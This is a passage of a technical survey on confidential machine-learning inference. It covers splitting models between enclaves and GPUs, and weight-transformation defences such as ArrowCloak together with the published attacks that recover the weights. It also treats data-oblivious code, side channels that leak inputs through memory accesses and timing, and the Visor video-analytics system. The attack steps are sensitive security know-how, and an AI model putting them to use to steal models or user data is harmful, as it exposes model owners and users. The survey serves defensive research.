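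In a language model, the private addition can be a set of *LoRA adapters*, small groups of extra weights trained alongside a fixed model. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) protects only the most sensitive adapters, because keeping all of them in the enclave caused too much communication. This saves time but again requires deciding which private weights are safe to expose.

### The cost for a language model

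*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) reports that the language model LLaMA-2 produced 8.44 tokens per second when split between an enclave and a GPU, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 in the enclave alone. The test model had only four layers and handled one request at a time. The paper is inconsistent about which parts run in the enclave, since its abstract puts the nonlinear layers there but its table of components puts the activation functions on the GPU.

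SecureInfer's security test gives little evidence about whether splitting protects a model. The attacker queried the model and trained an imitation on its answers. SecureInfer's defences reduced the share of tokens on which the imitation matched the original from 82.6% to 56.4%. But splitting a model does not change its answers, so the improvement probably came from the random changes that SecureInfer makes to its output. Nayan and colleagues did not test an attacker who reads the GPU's memory, which is the attacker that splitting is supposed to stop.

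### The security argument and its weak premises

The case for exposing part of a private model, or a transformed copy of it, runs roughly as follows:

1. The attacker cannot see inside the enclave.
2. The attacker has no public model similar enough to help decode what is on the GPU.
3. The transformation leaves no pattern that helps to undo it.
4. The attacker can therefore learn only from the model's answers, as with any online service.

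Most of this research assumes that the enclave is secure. The assumption about public models is usually false, because companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one. Li and colleagues tested one design from each of the five kinds they had found, giving an attacker the exposed weights and a public model. The stolen copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those made by an attacker who had only the model's answers, compared with 4.57 times when the model had no protection.

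Transforming the weights gives little protection against an attack that compares them with the public model from which the private one was fine-tuned. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. Scaling a column changes the arrow's length and shuffling the columns changes its place in the matrix, but neither changes its direction, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. The paper's attack, ArrowMatch, pairs each exposed arrow with the public model's arrow closest to it in direction, then corrects the lengths using a small number of the private model's answers. Against five published transformations, ArrowMatch was 1.67 times as successful as an attack using only the answers, compared with 1.70 times for an attack on an unprotected model.

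Reusing precomputed masks also leaves patterns that an attacker can exploit. Making a fresh mask requires a slow multiplication in the enclave, so some designers prepare a few masks at the start and combine them in new proportions for each request. With ten original masks, every later mask is a combination of those ten, however random the proportions. In a layer that handles thousands of numbers at once, such masks cover a tiny part of the possible range, and an attacker can work out which part by watching repeated requests. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) demonstrates the attack, recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

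The same flaw defeats SOTER's test for tampering, which mixes inputs with known outputs into the GPU's work. SOTER builds these test inputs from ten originals, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, return the correct outputs for them and falsify everything else. Slalom avoids the problem by using each mask only once.

### The break of ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows* also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the arrows' directions. It turns each column w into

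p · w + q · v,

where p and q are secret numbers that differ from column to column, and v is a secret arrow shared by all the columns in the matrix. It then shuffles the columns. To correct the GPU's result, the enclave needs only one small multiplication, of the input by v. Inference took 2.83 times less time than with the whole model in the enclave, and ArrowMatch did little better than an attack using only the answers.

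In August 2026, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak by exploiting the shared arrow. Suppose v points straight up, as (0, 0, 1). With p = 2 and q = 5, the column (3, 1, 2) becomes (6, 2, 9), which points in a new direction. Seen from above, however, (6, 2) still points the same way as (3, 1). The attacker doesn't know v at first, but every column contains some multiple of it, so it stands out as the direction in which the exposed columns vary most. The attack then has four steps:

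1. Estimate v from the exposed weights. In the three models where the researchers measured this, the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.
2. Remove that direction from both the exposed weights and the public model's weights.
3. Match the columns by what remains, which undoes the shuffling.
4. Estimate p and q for each column and solve for the private weights.

The last step uses the exposed column, so the recovered weights include the changes made by private training. The attacker needs the public model but not the private model's outputs.

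Across six combinations of model and task, Liu and colleagues restored between 99.92% and 100% of the columns to their original positions. The three recovered text and image classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. Two recovered image generators matched the originals less closely, with visible differences in fine detail. The attack on BERT-base, a small language model, took less than 12 seconds.

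*Game of Arrows* argued that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. Proving this requires showing that any method of breaking ArrowCloak would also solve Learning with Errors. Liu and colleagues point out that the paper only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble Learning with Errors, which doesn't prove that it is hard to solve, since an easy problem can resemble a hard one.

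The obvious fix is to use more shared vectors. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, whose columns have 768 dimensions. The task has two possible answers, so agreement of about 50% is no better than guessing.

| Shared arrows | Agreement with the original model | Enclave's correction work, relative to running the protected multiplications there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
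| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The repair protects the model fully only when the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. Even then, the attack restored the original order of 99.98% of the columns.

Other transformations may do better. GroupCover mixes groups of columns together, which hides their directions but requires much more computation in the enclave. *MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) splits an image model's filters into pieces and adds decoys. Its efficient form subtracts the same secret mixture from every filter in a layer, so the differences between filters remain visible. This looks like another shared pattern, although Liu and colleagues attacked only ArrowCloak. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues) describes existing transformations as either secure and slow or fast and insecure, and the results above support this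 description.

### Device owners, operators and fellow tenants

Most of these designs protect a model from the owner of the device it runs on, which may be a phone, a car or a customer's own computer. Slalom was meant for the cloud, where the operator may want to read a user's input. Shen and colleagues say SOTER could also protect a model from a cloud operator.

Fellow tenants normally cannot read the victim's GPU memory or the traffic between the two processors. They therefore cannot carry out the attacks on ArrowCloak and its predecessors, and transforming the weights adds little protection against these tenants.

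Splitting a model may even give another tenant more to measure. Work passes between the CPU and GPU at almost every layer, and masking the data does not change the number or size of the transfers. A tenant who could detect the transfers through contention might learn where layers begin and how large they are. This is an inference from the designs, since Li and colleagues and Saini and colleagues both exclude side channels from their threat models.

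The check on the GPU's answers could be more useful against other tenants. Saini and colleagues mention that an unprivileged co-located attacker might corrupt a victim's computation, for example to cause a chosen misclassification. Slalom's check would almost certainly catch the corruption, because it depends on numbers that never leave the enclave.

### Where splitting is still useful

In a data centre with confidential GPUs, there is little reason to split a model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a confidential GPU adds less than 7% overhead for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid's measurements showed that the overhead can be much larger with unsuitable serving software. Even so, a confidential GPU protects both the input and the weights, without relying on a transformation that someone may later undo. Several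 companies, including Tinfoil and NEAR AI, already sell inference on such hardware.

The case for splitting is stronger on cheaper hardware. Li and colleagues reported that in June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, while an RTX 4090, a consumer card without a protected region, cost less than $2,000. In 2026, Liu and colleagues found that mature support for protected regions was largely confined to NVIDIA's recent server GPUs. On machines without such GPUs, a private addition to a public model is the safest of the three ways to protect weights, provided that the whole addition stays in the enclave.

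Even the enclave may not be safe on a customer's device, though, because the owner of a phone or a car can take the hardware apart, while a cloud provider can lock its building. Li and colleagues count people with physical access among the attackers a TEE can stop, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that TEEs are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

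## Data-oblivious computation: making accesses independent of secrets

An enclave or a mask hides the numbers a program works on, but an attacker can often still find out which addresses the program accesses. A *data-oblivious* program has an access pattern that depends only on public information, so a fellow tenant or machine operator who records every address learns nothing secret from the pattern.

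### An exact definition

Poddar, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2020), in *Visor*, define the property for a system that analyses video in the cloud. Let trace(x) be everything the observer records while the program processes the input x, which includes the addresses of all the code and data it uses and the encrypted contents of those addresses. Let L be the public information, such as the size of the input. The program is data-oblivious if there is an efficient second program S, the *simulator*, such that for every input x

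S(L) ≈ trace(x).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient observer can tell the real trace from the simulator's output. The simulator never receives x, so its output contains nothing secret about x. If the relation holds, the real trace reveals nothing secret about x to such an observer either.

Suppose a program looks up one row in a table of four, and the row number is secret. An ordinary lookup leaves one address in the trace, and without the row number a simulator could only guess which. A program that reads all four rows in order leaves the same trace every time, so the simulator can simply list the four addresses. Similarly, in most of the proofs by Poddar and colleagues, the simulator generates a random input of the right size, runs the real program on it and outputs the trace.

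The trace can differ between runs, provided its probability distribution does not depend on which items the program accesses. *Oblivious RAM* (ORAM), a general method for hiding accesses, achieves this by moving each item to a new random place after every use.

Encryption does not make a program oblivious, because the addresses stay visible. Constant running time does not either, because two lookups can take equally long and touch different rows. An oblivious program can still run faster on some inputs if the processor handles some numbers faster than others. An attacker can average out added noise over many requests, but averaging does not help against an oblivious program, because the secret does not affect the trace.

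### Three building blocks

Poddar and colleagues build their algorithms from three operations that earlier researchers had also used.

The first is assignment without a branch. In max-pooling, for example, the oblivious version loads the new number and the largest so far into registers, the processor's internal storage, and uses the CMOV instruction to keep the larger one. It then writes the result to memory whether or not it has changed. Other programs cannot observe the choice because it happens between registers.

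The second is sorting by a fixed network. Ordinary sorting programs decide what to compare next from the results so far. A *bitonic network* compares the same pairs of positions in the same order for every list of a given length, and swaps each pair if necessary by oblivious assignment. To sort eight items, it first sorts pairs, then merges the pairs into fours and the fours into eight. These stages take one, two and three rounds, with four comparisons in each round, so the total is 24. For n = 2^k items, the number of compare-and-swaps is

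(n / 2) · k(k + 1) / 2.

For 1,024 items this gives 28,160 comparisons, while a good ordinary method needs about 10,000. Sorting also helps hide how many results a program has found. The program adds dummy results up to a fixed total, sorts the real ones to one end and reads a fixed number from that end.

The third is array access by scanning. An array of 1,024 four-byte numbers fills 4,096 bytes, or 64 cache lines of 64 bytes. To fetch one number without revealing its position, the program reads from all 64 lines and uses oblivious assignment to keep the right value. If the observer can tell only which lines the program touches, the program can read one number per line instead of all 1,024.

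### Branches that reveal the answer

Matrix multiplication already has a fixed access pattern, so most of a neural network needs no change, but the remaining branches can leak information. *PRIVADO* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this on two image classifiers written with the Torch framework and running in an SGX enclave. Torch implemented ReLU as a branch that replaced a number only if it was at or below a threshold, so the memory accesses revealed which neurons were active.

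The attacker controls the operating system and can also use the service as a customer. They send it their own images, record which way the branches go in the last ReLU layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from that record. They then apply the classifier to the branch records from other users' images. With 10,000 training images, the classifier identified the label of handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and of small colour photographs with 71%, close to the networks' own accuracies of 99% and 79%.

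These figures assume a complete record of the accesses. An operating system could obtain one by giving the enclave so little memory that each move to another page causes an interruption. Grover and colleagues say that a cache attack could collect similar information, which would make the method more feasible for another tenant, but they did not demonstrate such an attack.

They then wrote a tool that removes the branches automatically. It searches the framework's code for branches that depend on the input or the weights, and ignores those that depend only on public facts such as a layer's size. Every branch they examined either saved a value or did nothing, and a conditional move can replace any such branch.

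Removing the branches slowed 11 networks by about 1% on average. The system's total overhead averaged 17.18%, mostly because the larger networks did not fit in the enclave's 90 megabytes of memory. AlexNet, an image classifier, took 0.99 seconds outside the enclave, 1.88 seconds inside it and 1.885 seconds inside it with oblivious code.

### Tables too large to scan

Scanning works well for small arrays but not for a language model's embedding table, where the row number identifies the user's token. GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, has 50,257 rows of 1,024 numbers. At four bytes per number, a scan reads about 3.2 million cache lines to fetch a row that fills 64.

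Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, replace the table with a calculation. They use Deep Hash Embedding (DHE), a method that other researchers had designed to save memory. It puts the token number x through k hash functions of the form

y_i = ((a_i · x + b_i) mod p_i) mod 1,000,000,

where a_i, b_i and p_i are fixed numbers. It scales the results to lie between −1 and 1, and a small neural network turns them into the embedding. For GPT-2 medium, Umar and colleagues used 2,048 hash functions and four layers. Every token goes through the same steps at the same addresses.

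The table gives times for one request with a 256-token prompt, on a server CPU with the model in an SGX enclave. Path ORAM and Circuit ORAM are two versions of oblivious RAM.

| Method | Prefill | Each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Full scan | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| DHE | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

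Over a whole answer, DHE was 2% to 5% slower than the unprotected model. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also rose slightly, from 14.6 to 15.0, even after the researchers had retrained the whole model. An operator cannot simply switch DHE on, as they can with Privado's compiler.

Data-oblivious lookups slow recommendation models much more than they slow language models. Recommendation models predict what a user will click on by looking up facts such as past purchases in many tables, some with millions of rows. The best combination, with scans for small tables and hashing for large ones, increased the time for a batch of 32 predictions from 1.58 to 11.9 milliseconds on one dataset and from 2.02 to 17.5 milliseconds on another. Circuit ORAM took 23.9 and 39.9 milliseconds. Recommendation models probably slow down more because lookups make up most of their work but only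 a small part of a language model's.

DHE covers only part of a request's path. Umar and colleagues assume that the user's own device converts text to tokens and back, so their method does not address leaks from detokenization on the server. It also does not hide the prompt's length.

### Skipping work without showing what was skipped

Obliviousness is harder to achieve in models that save time by skipping work. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in training rather than inference. Its networks have a last layer with one neuron for each of up to 325,056 labels. To avoid computing all of them, the software sorts neurons into buckets by similarity and uses only the buckets that match the current input. The choice of buckets reveals something about the input.

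TENNOR pads every bucket to the same size and reads them all in a fixed order. It obliviously copies each bucket's neurons to the inputs in the batch that need them. Fixed sorting networks arrange the bucket requests before this pass and restore their original order afterwards. Although the program reads every bucket, it does the compute-intensive arithmetic only on neurons from the selected buckets.

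On the largest dataset, TENNOR took 26 minutes to process a batch of 32 inputs, compared with 208 hours for a version based on Path ORAM. It was at least about 13 times faster on the smaller datasets. These comparisons favour TENNOR, which used up to 44 threads while the ORAM version used one. Qu and colleagues did not compare TENNOR's speed with unprotected training, so the overhead of obliviousness is unknown. TENNOR is still far too slow for large datasets. They estimate that one pass through the largest would take 24,364 hours, or nearly three years, while the smallest would take 30.5 hours.

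Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem during inference. For each token, the simplest oblivious version of gpt-oss-20b would run all 32 experts in each layer and discard the results of 28, doing eight times as much expert arithmetic as the standard model.

### Messages on a fixed schedule

A program that runs on both a CPU and a GPU also exposes the messages between them. *Telekine* (Hunt, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed that the timing of these messages can reveal what is in an image. A GPU runs a network as a series of small programs called *kernels*, roughly one per layer, and signals the CPU as each one finishes. The attacker controls the software on the CPU and measures how long each kernel takes, while the image stays encrypted.

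On an AMD GPU running ResNet-50, these times distinguished two classes of image with 78% accuracy. If both classes are equally common, that is an advantage of 2 × 0.78 − 1 = 0.56. Accuracy fell to 55% for three classes and 42% for four. The total running time gave results only slightly better than guessing. Hunt and colleagues suspect that the GPU multiplies by zero faster than by other numbers. In preliminary tests, the attack was much weaker on NVIDIA GPUs. Another tenant does not receive the completion signals and would have to infer the times from contention.

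Telekine makes the size and timing of its messages independent of the data. The customer's main program runs on their own computer and sends encrypted commands over the internet to a GPU with a protected region. Commands to start kernels and commands to copy data leave on separate fixed schedules, in messages of fixed sizes. When the program has nothing to send, Telekine sends a dummy message. It also collects results at fixed times, so their timing does not reveal to the cloud's software when a kernel finished.

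The overhead depends heavily on how many images the service processes at once. The table gives the times for ResNet-50.

| Connection | Images per batch | Unprotected | Telekine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, Austin to Dallas | 1 | 20 ms | 200 ms |
| Internet, Austin to Dallas | 8 | 69 ms | 241 ms |
| Internet, Austin to Dallas | 64 | 462 ms | 481 ms |
| Simulated network | 64 | 233 ms | 389 ms |
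| Simulated network | 256 | 988 ms | 1,195 ms |

Across three image models, Telekine's overhead for batches of 64 was between 0% and 8% on the internet connection. However, the unprotected service was unusually slow there, and the results varied by more than the difference between the two systems. The simulated network is probably a better guide, and the overhead there was 52% to 67% for the same batch size. Telekine would be very slow for a service that answers one request at a time.

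Telekine hides the total running time only if the customer chooses that option. The schedule can also reveal the type of work, because image models and graph algorithms used different schedules. Telekine assumes that the GPU has no side channels between tenants, for example because it runs only one tenant's work at a time, so it does not address contention between tenants on a shared GPU.

### When public information reveals a secret

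The definition protects only what the designer leaves out of L. If L included the user's prompt, any efficient program would count as oblivious. TENNOR, for example, treats the positions of the non-zero numbers in each input as public. If each position stands for a word, as is common in text classification, this reveals which words a document contains. Qu and colleagues estimate that hiding the positions would add at most 0.07% to the running time, but their main system does not hide them.

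Limits on size cause subtler problems. Poddar and colleagues treat the maximum number of objects in a video frame as public, and process that many objects in every frame. A fixed limit reveals little, but if the operator raised it whenever a street became crowded, the change would reveal the crowd. An attacker who knows the limit can also put more objects than it allows in front of the camera, so that the system may miss some. Poddar and colleagues suggest processing such frames separately with a much higher limit, but this reveals which frames they are.

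Padding prompts for language models involves a similar trade-off. A service that pads every prompt to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens reveals at most two bits about the prompt's original length, since there are only four possible padded lengths. But a prompt of 257 tokens takes as much computation as one of 512.

### Compilers and finer observation

Compilers can reintroduce branches, so oblivious source code does not guarantee an oblivious compiled program. Poddar and colleagues wrote the basic operations in assembly language and checked the compiled program by hand. Grover and colleagues recorded every instruction and memory address while their networks processed test images, and found no differences between inputs. This is good evidence for the inputs they tried, but it cannot rule out a branch that only an unusual input would trigger.

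Qu and colleagues turned off compiler optimisation as a precaution, but do not claim that the whole compiled program is oblivious. This precaution is not reliable, since Spielman and colleagues found a version of TensorFlow whose ReLU leaked only when optimisation was off.

Reading one number from each line of the array takes less work than reading every number, but it hides the chosen entry fully only from observers who cannot see positions within a line. Suppose the program needs entry 500 of the 1,024-number array, counting from zero. That entry is at position 4 in line 31, so the program reads position 4 in every line. An observer who sees only lines learns nothing, but one who can see positions within a line learns 4 of the 10 bits of the entry's number. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that observe these positions from the same core. Poddar and colleagues therefore turn off simultaneous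 multithreading, which customers can check through attestation. The alternative to turning it off is to read all 1,024 numbers.

### Signals outside the trace

A proof of obliviousness covers only the signals in the trace. Poddar and colleagues exclude power use, timing and attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether it needs them. The attack by Hunt and colleagues shows why timing matters. If fast multiplication by zero causes the leak, a network can access the same addresses for every image and still take a different time for each.

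Oblivious code can still leak secrets through encrypted memory. An oblivious assignment writes to memory whether or not the value changes, but under the kind of encryption that Yuan and colleagues attacked, an observer can tell from the ciphertext whether it did. The definition includes encrypted contents in the trace, and a simulator can imitate them only if every write produces ciphertext that looks new. Otherwise, the guarantee fails against an operator who can read the victim's encrypted memory, though it can still hold against a fellow tenant who sees only which cache lines the program uses.

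## Visor: confidential video analytics in the cloud

Companies with many traffic or security cameras often send the video to a cloud service that counts cars or detects intruders. Running a large neural network on every frame would take a lot of computation, so these services first use less demanding programs to find whatever is moving. The amount of computation then depends on what the video shows, and data-oblivious programs have to remove this dependence. In 2020, Poddar and colleagues presented Visor, which removes it throughout a video service, from the camera to the GPU, and measured the overhead on real footage.

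### Work that follows the picture

The researchers modelled Visor on Rocket, Microsoft's platform for video analytics. A typical service of this kind has four stages:

1. The CPU decompresses the video into frames.
2. *Background subtraction* marks the pixels that differ from the usual scene.
3. Another program finds each group of marked pixels and computes its *bounding box*, the smallest rectangle that contains it.
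4. The CPU cuts these rectangles out of the frame, and a neural network on the GPU classifies them as cars, people and so on.

In a variant, the GPU receives the whole frame and finds the objects itself, using a detector such as Yolo. The CPU stages then only skip frames without movement. Either version can also track objects from frame to frame, for example to see which cars turn left.

The CPU stages can keep up with a camera's frame rate and save a lot of GPU time. But they send data to the GPU only when something moves, so an attacker who counts the transfers learns how many moving objects each frame contains without decrypting anything. If the camera is inside a house, the attacker can tell when someone is home.

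Some recent models leak information about still images in a similar way. In *Shape and Substance*, Hadad and Guri (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. These models cut an image into a grid of m × n patches that suits its proportions, then add a reduced copy of the whole image as one more patch. A tall phone photo gives three patches and a square document gives five. On a desktop computer, square images took about 2.3 times as long as tall or wide ones, and running time alone identified the shape with 100% accuracy. An unprivileged program on the same computer can observe this time from the CPU load. Older models hid the shape because they resized every image to the same square, although this wasted computation.

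### Tracing outlines from memory accesses

The program that computes the bounding boxes can leak more than a count. The standard routine in OpenCV, a widely used vision library, follows a method that Suzuki and Abe published in 1985. It scans the black-and-white picture from background subtraction until it finds the edge of a white area, then follows that edge around the area. The sequence of memory addresses it accesses therefore traces the object's outline.

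An attacker can convert these addresses into positions in the image because software stores images row by row. Suppose the image is 1,280 pixels wide and each pixel takes one byte. Each row then fills 20 cache lines of 64 bytes. Counting from zero, line 10,007 holds columns 448 to 511 of row 500.

Poddar and colleagues simulated an attack by recording which cache lines the routine accessed, and from these they recovered the shapes and positions of all the moving objects. They point out that size and shape can be enough to show that a person is a baby or uses a wheelchair. They call the recovered shapes exact, but with one byte per pixel a single access would locate an edge only to within 64 pixels horizontally, so any finer detail would have to come from the order of the accesses.

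The simulation gave the attacker a complete and noiseless record. Someone who controls the operating system might obtain a record nearly as good. Xu and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that such an attacker can reconstruct entire images by observing which memory pages an image decoder uses. A fellow tenant would find it much harder, because a 1,280 × 720 image fills 14,400 cache lines at one byte per pixel, and the tenant would have to follow them through a shared cache in the 33 milliseconds before the next frame. Poddar and colleagues did not attempt this. Their result is strong evidence of what an operator could learn, but it shows what a tenant could learn only in principle.

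### Padding at the camera

A video leaks information even before it reaches the cloud. Compression produces *keyframes*, which contain a complete picture, and *interframes*, which store only the changes from an earlier frame. A passing car makes the next interframe larger, and encryption does not hide the size.

*Tracking without Seeing* (Yetim, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that these sizes can reveal a vehicle's location. In a simulation of four cameras watching a road, the system used only the sizes of the encrypted packets to estimate a moving vehicle's position, with an average error of 2.33 metres, about half a car's length. A busy street would be harder, because the system had already been trained on the same camera positions, the background hardly changed, and there was only one vehicle at a time. The attacker only has to receive the cameras' wireless signals, so isolating tenants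 from each other in the cloud would not prevent this attack.

In Visor, the camera adds dummy bits until every frame has the same size. Padding interframes to the size of keyframes would cancel their size advantage, so the camera sends only keyframes. Visor also pads each row of blocks within the frame, for reasons related to decoding. At 1,280 × 720 pixels, frames average about 95 kilobytes when padded as a whole and about 140 kilobytes when each row is padded separately.

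Poddar and colleagues call this last increase modest, but the total increase in bandwidth is large. At 30 frames per second, frames of 140 kilobytes need about 34 megabits per second, compared with 4 for the ordinary compressed stream. A city with hundreds of cameras on mobile connections might find this bandwidth harder to provide than the extra computation in the cloud.

An owner who cannot change a camera's software could pad the video on a small computer beside it, or do without padding. Without padding, Visor's total overhead falls from between 2 and 6 times to between 1.6 and 2.9 times, but anyone watching the network can again see the bitrate. Visor can also hide how it decodes interframes. In the test videos, about 99% of the blocks in interframes were copied with changes from an earlier frame, and 90% came from within three blocks. Visor decodes every block as if it were copied this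 way and searches only nearby blocks, which causes occasional small errors in the picture.

### Decoding without revealing the path

Decoding was the slowest stage to protect. VP8, the video format that Visor uses, divides a frame into square blocks and describes each block by a list of numbers called *coefficients*. It gives common values shorter codes than rare ones. The decoder reads one bit at a time and follows the branches of a tree until it reaches a leaf, which gives the coefficient. An attacker who sees which branches the decoder takes learns the coefficient. How fast the decoder moves through the compressed data also reveals how many coefficients each part contains.

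Visor does the same work at every node in the tree. It reads one bit and outputs one value, which is a real coefficient at a leaf and a dummy everywhere else. A fixed sorting network then moves the real coefficients to one end of the resulting list, in pixel order, and the decoder copies them into the picture.

Sorting takes up to 83% of the decoding time. One large sort takes more work than many small ones, so Visor sorts each row of blocks separately. For example, a bitonic network needs 28,160 comparisons for a list of 1,024 items, but only 16 × 672 = 10,752 for 16 lists of 64. Sorting by row would let the attacker see how many bits each row contains, so the camera has to pad the rows to a fixed size.

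| Decoder, for a frame of 1,280 × 720 pixels | Time per frame |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VP8 decoder | 4 to 5 ms |
| Oblivious, sorting a whole frame | About 850 ms |
| Oblivious, sorting one row of blocks at a time | About 140 ms |

Even the faster version takes about 30 times as long as the ordinary decoder. It would decode only seven such frames per second if it processed them one at a time. Keyframes do not depend on each other, so a server can decode several at once. Lower resolutions and bitrates also speed up decoding, and Poddar and colleagues cite evidence that lower-quality video is often good enough for recognising objects.

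The decoder must also hide which of several rules it uses to predict each block from the pixels above and to the left, because the choice reveals which pixels resemble each other. Visor applies all the rules and obliviously selects the right result.

### Finding and cutting out the objects

Background subtraction keeps a record of the colours that each pixel normally has. The method in Visor describes them by up to four bell curves, or *components*. A new colour x belongs to the background if

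p(x) = π₁N₁(x) + … + π_B N_B(x)

is above a threshold, where N_m(x) is the height of curve m at that colour, π_m is the curve's weight, and B is the number of curves that count as background. A pixel on a blank wall may need one curve, while a pixel on a moving branch may need three. The ordinary program updates only the curves it needs, so its accesses show which parts of the scene are changing. Visor always updates four, giving the unused ones a weight of zero. This takes only 1.8 times as long as the ordinary program, because the processor can update all four curves with the same instructions.

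Visor finds the bounding boxes with an older method, adapted by the researchers, that reads the pixels in a fixed order. On the first pass, the program gives each white pixel the label of a white neighbour it has already read, or a new label if there is none. On the second pass, it merges labels that belong together. Visor does not use the routine that follows outlines because an oblivious version would have to scan the whole image at every step, which took about 1,200 times as long in the researchers' tests.

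If an object is shaped like the letter U, the program reads the tops of the two arms first and labels them 1 and 2, because nothing yet connects them. When it reaches the bottom, it finds pixels that touch both labels and records that the labels belong to the same object. The second pass combines the two boxes into one. The program performs the same operations on black and white pixels, so its memory accesses do not depend on the object's shape.

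The method needs a public limit on the number of labels. It runs faster when several processor cores each process a horizontal strip of the picture, and a further step then joins objects that span more than one strip. This reduced the time to a few milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for the ordinary routine.

Cutting out an object could reveal both where it is and how large it is. The obvious way to hide the position is to slide a window over every possible place in the frame and copy its contents each time, keeping only the right copy. For a window of 128 × 128 pixels in a frame of 1,280 × 720, this would mean copying

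1,153 × 593 × 128 × 128 ≈ 11.2 billion pixels.

Visor splits the search in two. It first slides a full-width strip down the frame and keeps the strip that contains the object. It then slides the window along that strip. The first search copies about 97 million pixels and the second about 19 million, in total roughly one-hundredth as many as a single undivided search. Visor also moves several rows or columns at a time, and with this improvement, cutting out an object of this size took 0.8 milliseconds.

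To hide an object's size, Visor cuts out a rectangle large enough for any object in the video and enlarges the object to fill it. The first version of this step took tens of milliseconds for large objects. The researchers reduced this to about one millisecond by enlarging the image in one direction, rearranging it in memory, and then enlarging it in the other direction.

Tracking is optional and needs similar limits. The ordinary program looks for distinctive points, such as corners, and its memory accesses reveal where they are. Visor processes a fixed number of candidate points and keeps a fixed number of results, which less than doubled the running time.

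### One car on its way to the GPU

If Visor sent the GPU only real objects, the number of transfers would reveal the number of objects. It could always send the maximum number by adding dummy objects, but then the GPU would waste most of its time processing them. Visor avoids both problems with a buffer between the CPU and GPU.

Suppose a frame contains one car. In the researchers' set-up, no frame had more than five objects worth classifying, the buffer had 50 places, and the GPU took two or three objects per frame, depending on the video. With two per frame, the following happens:

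1. The CPU produces five images of identical size, one of the car and four dummies. It encrypts them and adds them to the buffer.
2. A fixed sorting network moves real objects towards the end from which the GPU is served, and dummies towards the other end.
3. The CPU sends the two images at the serving end. If no earlier objects are waiting, these are the car and one dummy.
4. The GPU decrypts and classifies both images. It uses instructions that pick the larger of two numbers without a branch, so ReLU and max-pooling do not leak either.
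5. When the next frame arrives, its five images overwrite dummies that the GPU never had to process.

For every frame, an observer sees five images enter the buffer and two leave it, whether the street is empty or full. The GPU processes one dummy image instead of four. Sorting took less than 5 milliseconds for buffers of fewer than 50 places, and traffic between the processors stayed below 70 megabytes per second, a small part of the connection's capacity.

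The buffer also absorbs short bursts. If five cars appear in one frame and none in the next two, the GPU classifies two immediately, two more a frame later and the last one a frame after that. At 30 frames per second, the last car waits about 67 milliseconds. In a long burst, with five real objects in every frame and only two leaving, the buffer would overflow at the 17th frame, just over half a second in, and Visor would start to lose objects. The operator therefore must choose a rate that suits the busiest periods. Poddar and colleagues recommend twice the average number of objects per frame.

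### The measured cost

The researchers tested Visor on four private videos, two from traffic cameras in Bellevue, near Seattle, and two from cameras at commercial data centres. They used a six-core Intel desktop processor and an NVIDIA GTX 780 graphics card with 3 gigabytes of memory.

For the service that classifies cut-out objects, hiding the accesses made the whole system 2.2 to 5.9 times slower than an ordinary one. With small networks such as AlexNet, the CPU limited the speed, so the slowdown depended on how long oblivious decoding and image processing took. With larger networks such as VGG, the GPU was the limit, and only the dummy objects added to the running time. If the GPU takes twice the average number of objects, about half of its work is wasted, which alone makes it about twice as slow. The service that sends whole frames to Yolo also took about twice as long.

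The number of cameras one GPU can serve depends on the size of the network. The card could classify about 403 objects per second with AlexNet and 44 with VGG-19. A camera producing 30 frames per second with two objects in each frame requires 60 classifications per second, so the card could handle six such cameras with AlexNet but could not keep up with one using VGG-19.

These figures measure the overhead of obliviousness, and the researchers tested the overhead of the enclaves separately. SGX provided only 93.5 megabytes of protected memory, but background subtraction at full resolution needed 132. Running it in the enclave increased its time from about 6 milliseconds to 225, even without oblivious code. Adding Visor's protections made the enclave version of the service another 2.4 times slower. At 320 × 180 pixels, the ordinary service fitted into protected memory, and the enclave added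 almost no overhead. The often-quoted range of 2 to 6 times therefore understates how much complete protection would have slowed the processing of high-resolution video in 2020.

Visor's algorithms were up to 1,000 times faster than simple oblivious versions of the same programs. The researchers also tested Obfuscuro, a general tool for making programs oblivious. It took 8.5 hours to cut out one object of 128 × 128 pixels, which Visor did in 0.8 milliseconds. Unlike Visor, Obfuscuro also hides which program is running, but it is too slow for video. Visor's speed comes from redesigning each algorithm around images, so a new kind of analysis would need its own redesign.

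### What Visor takes for granted

Visor's guarantee depends on several limits that the operator makes public. They include the maximum number of objects in a frame, the maximum height and width of an object, the number of labels, and the number of bits in each row of blocks. The model owner can choose these limits from public videos, or the customer can measure them in a few minutes of their own video. The second option leaks a little information, since the maximum size of an object in a home video could indicate how close people come to the camera.

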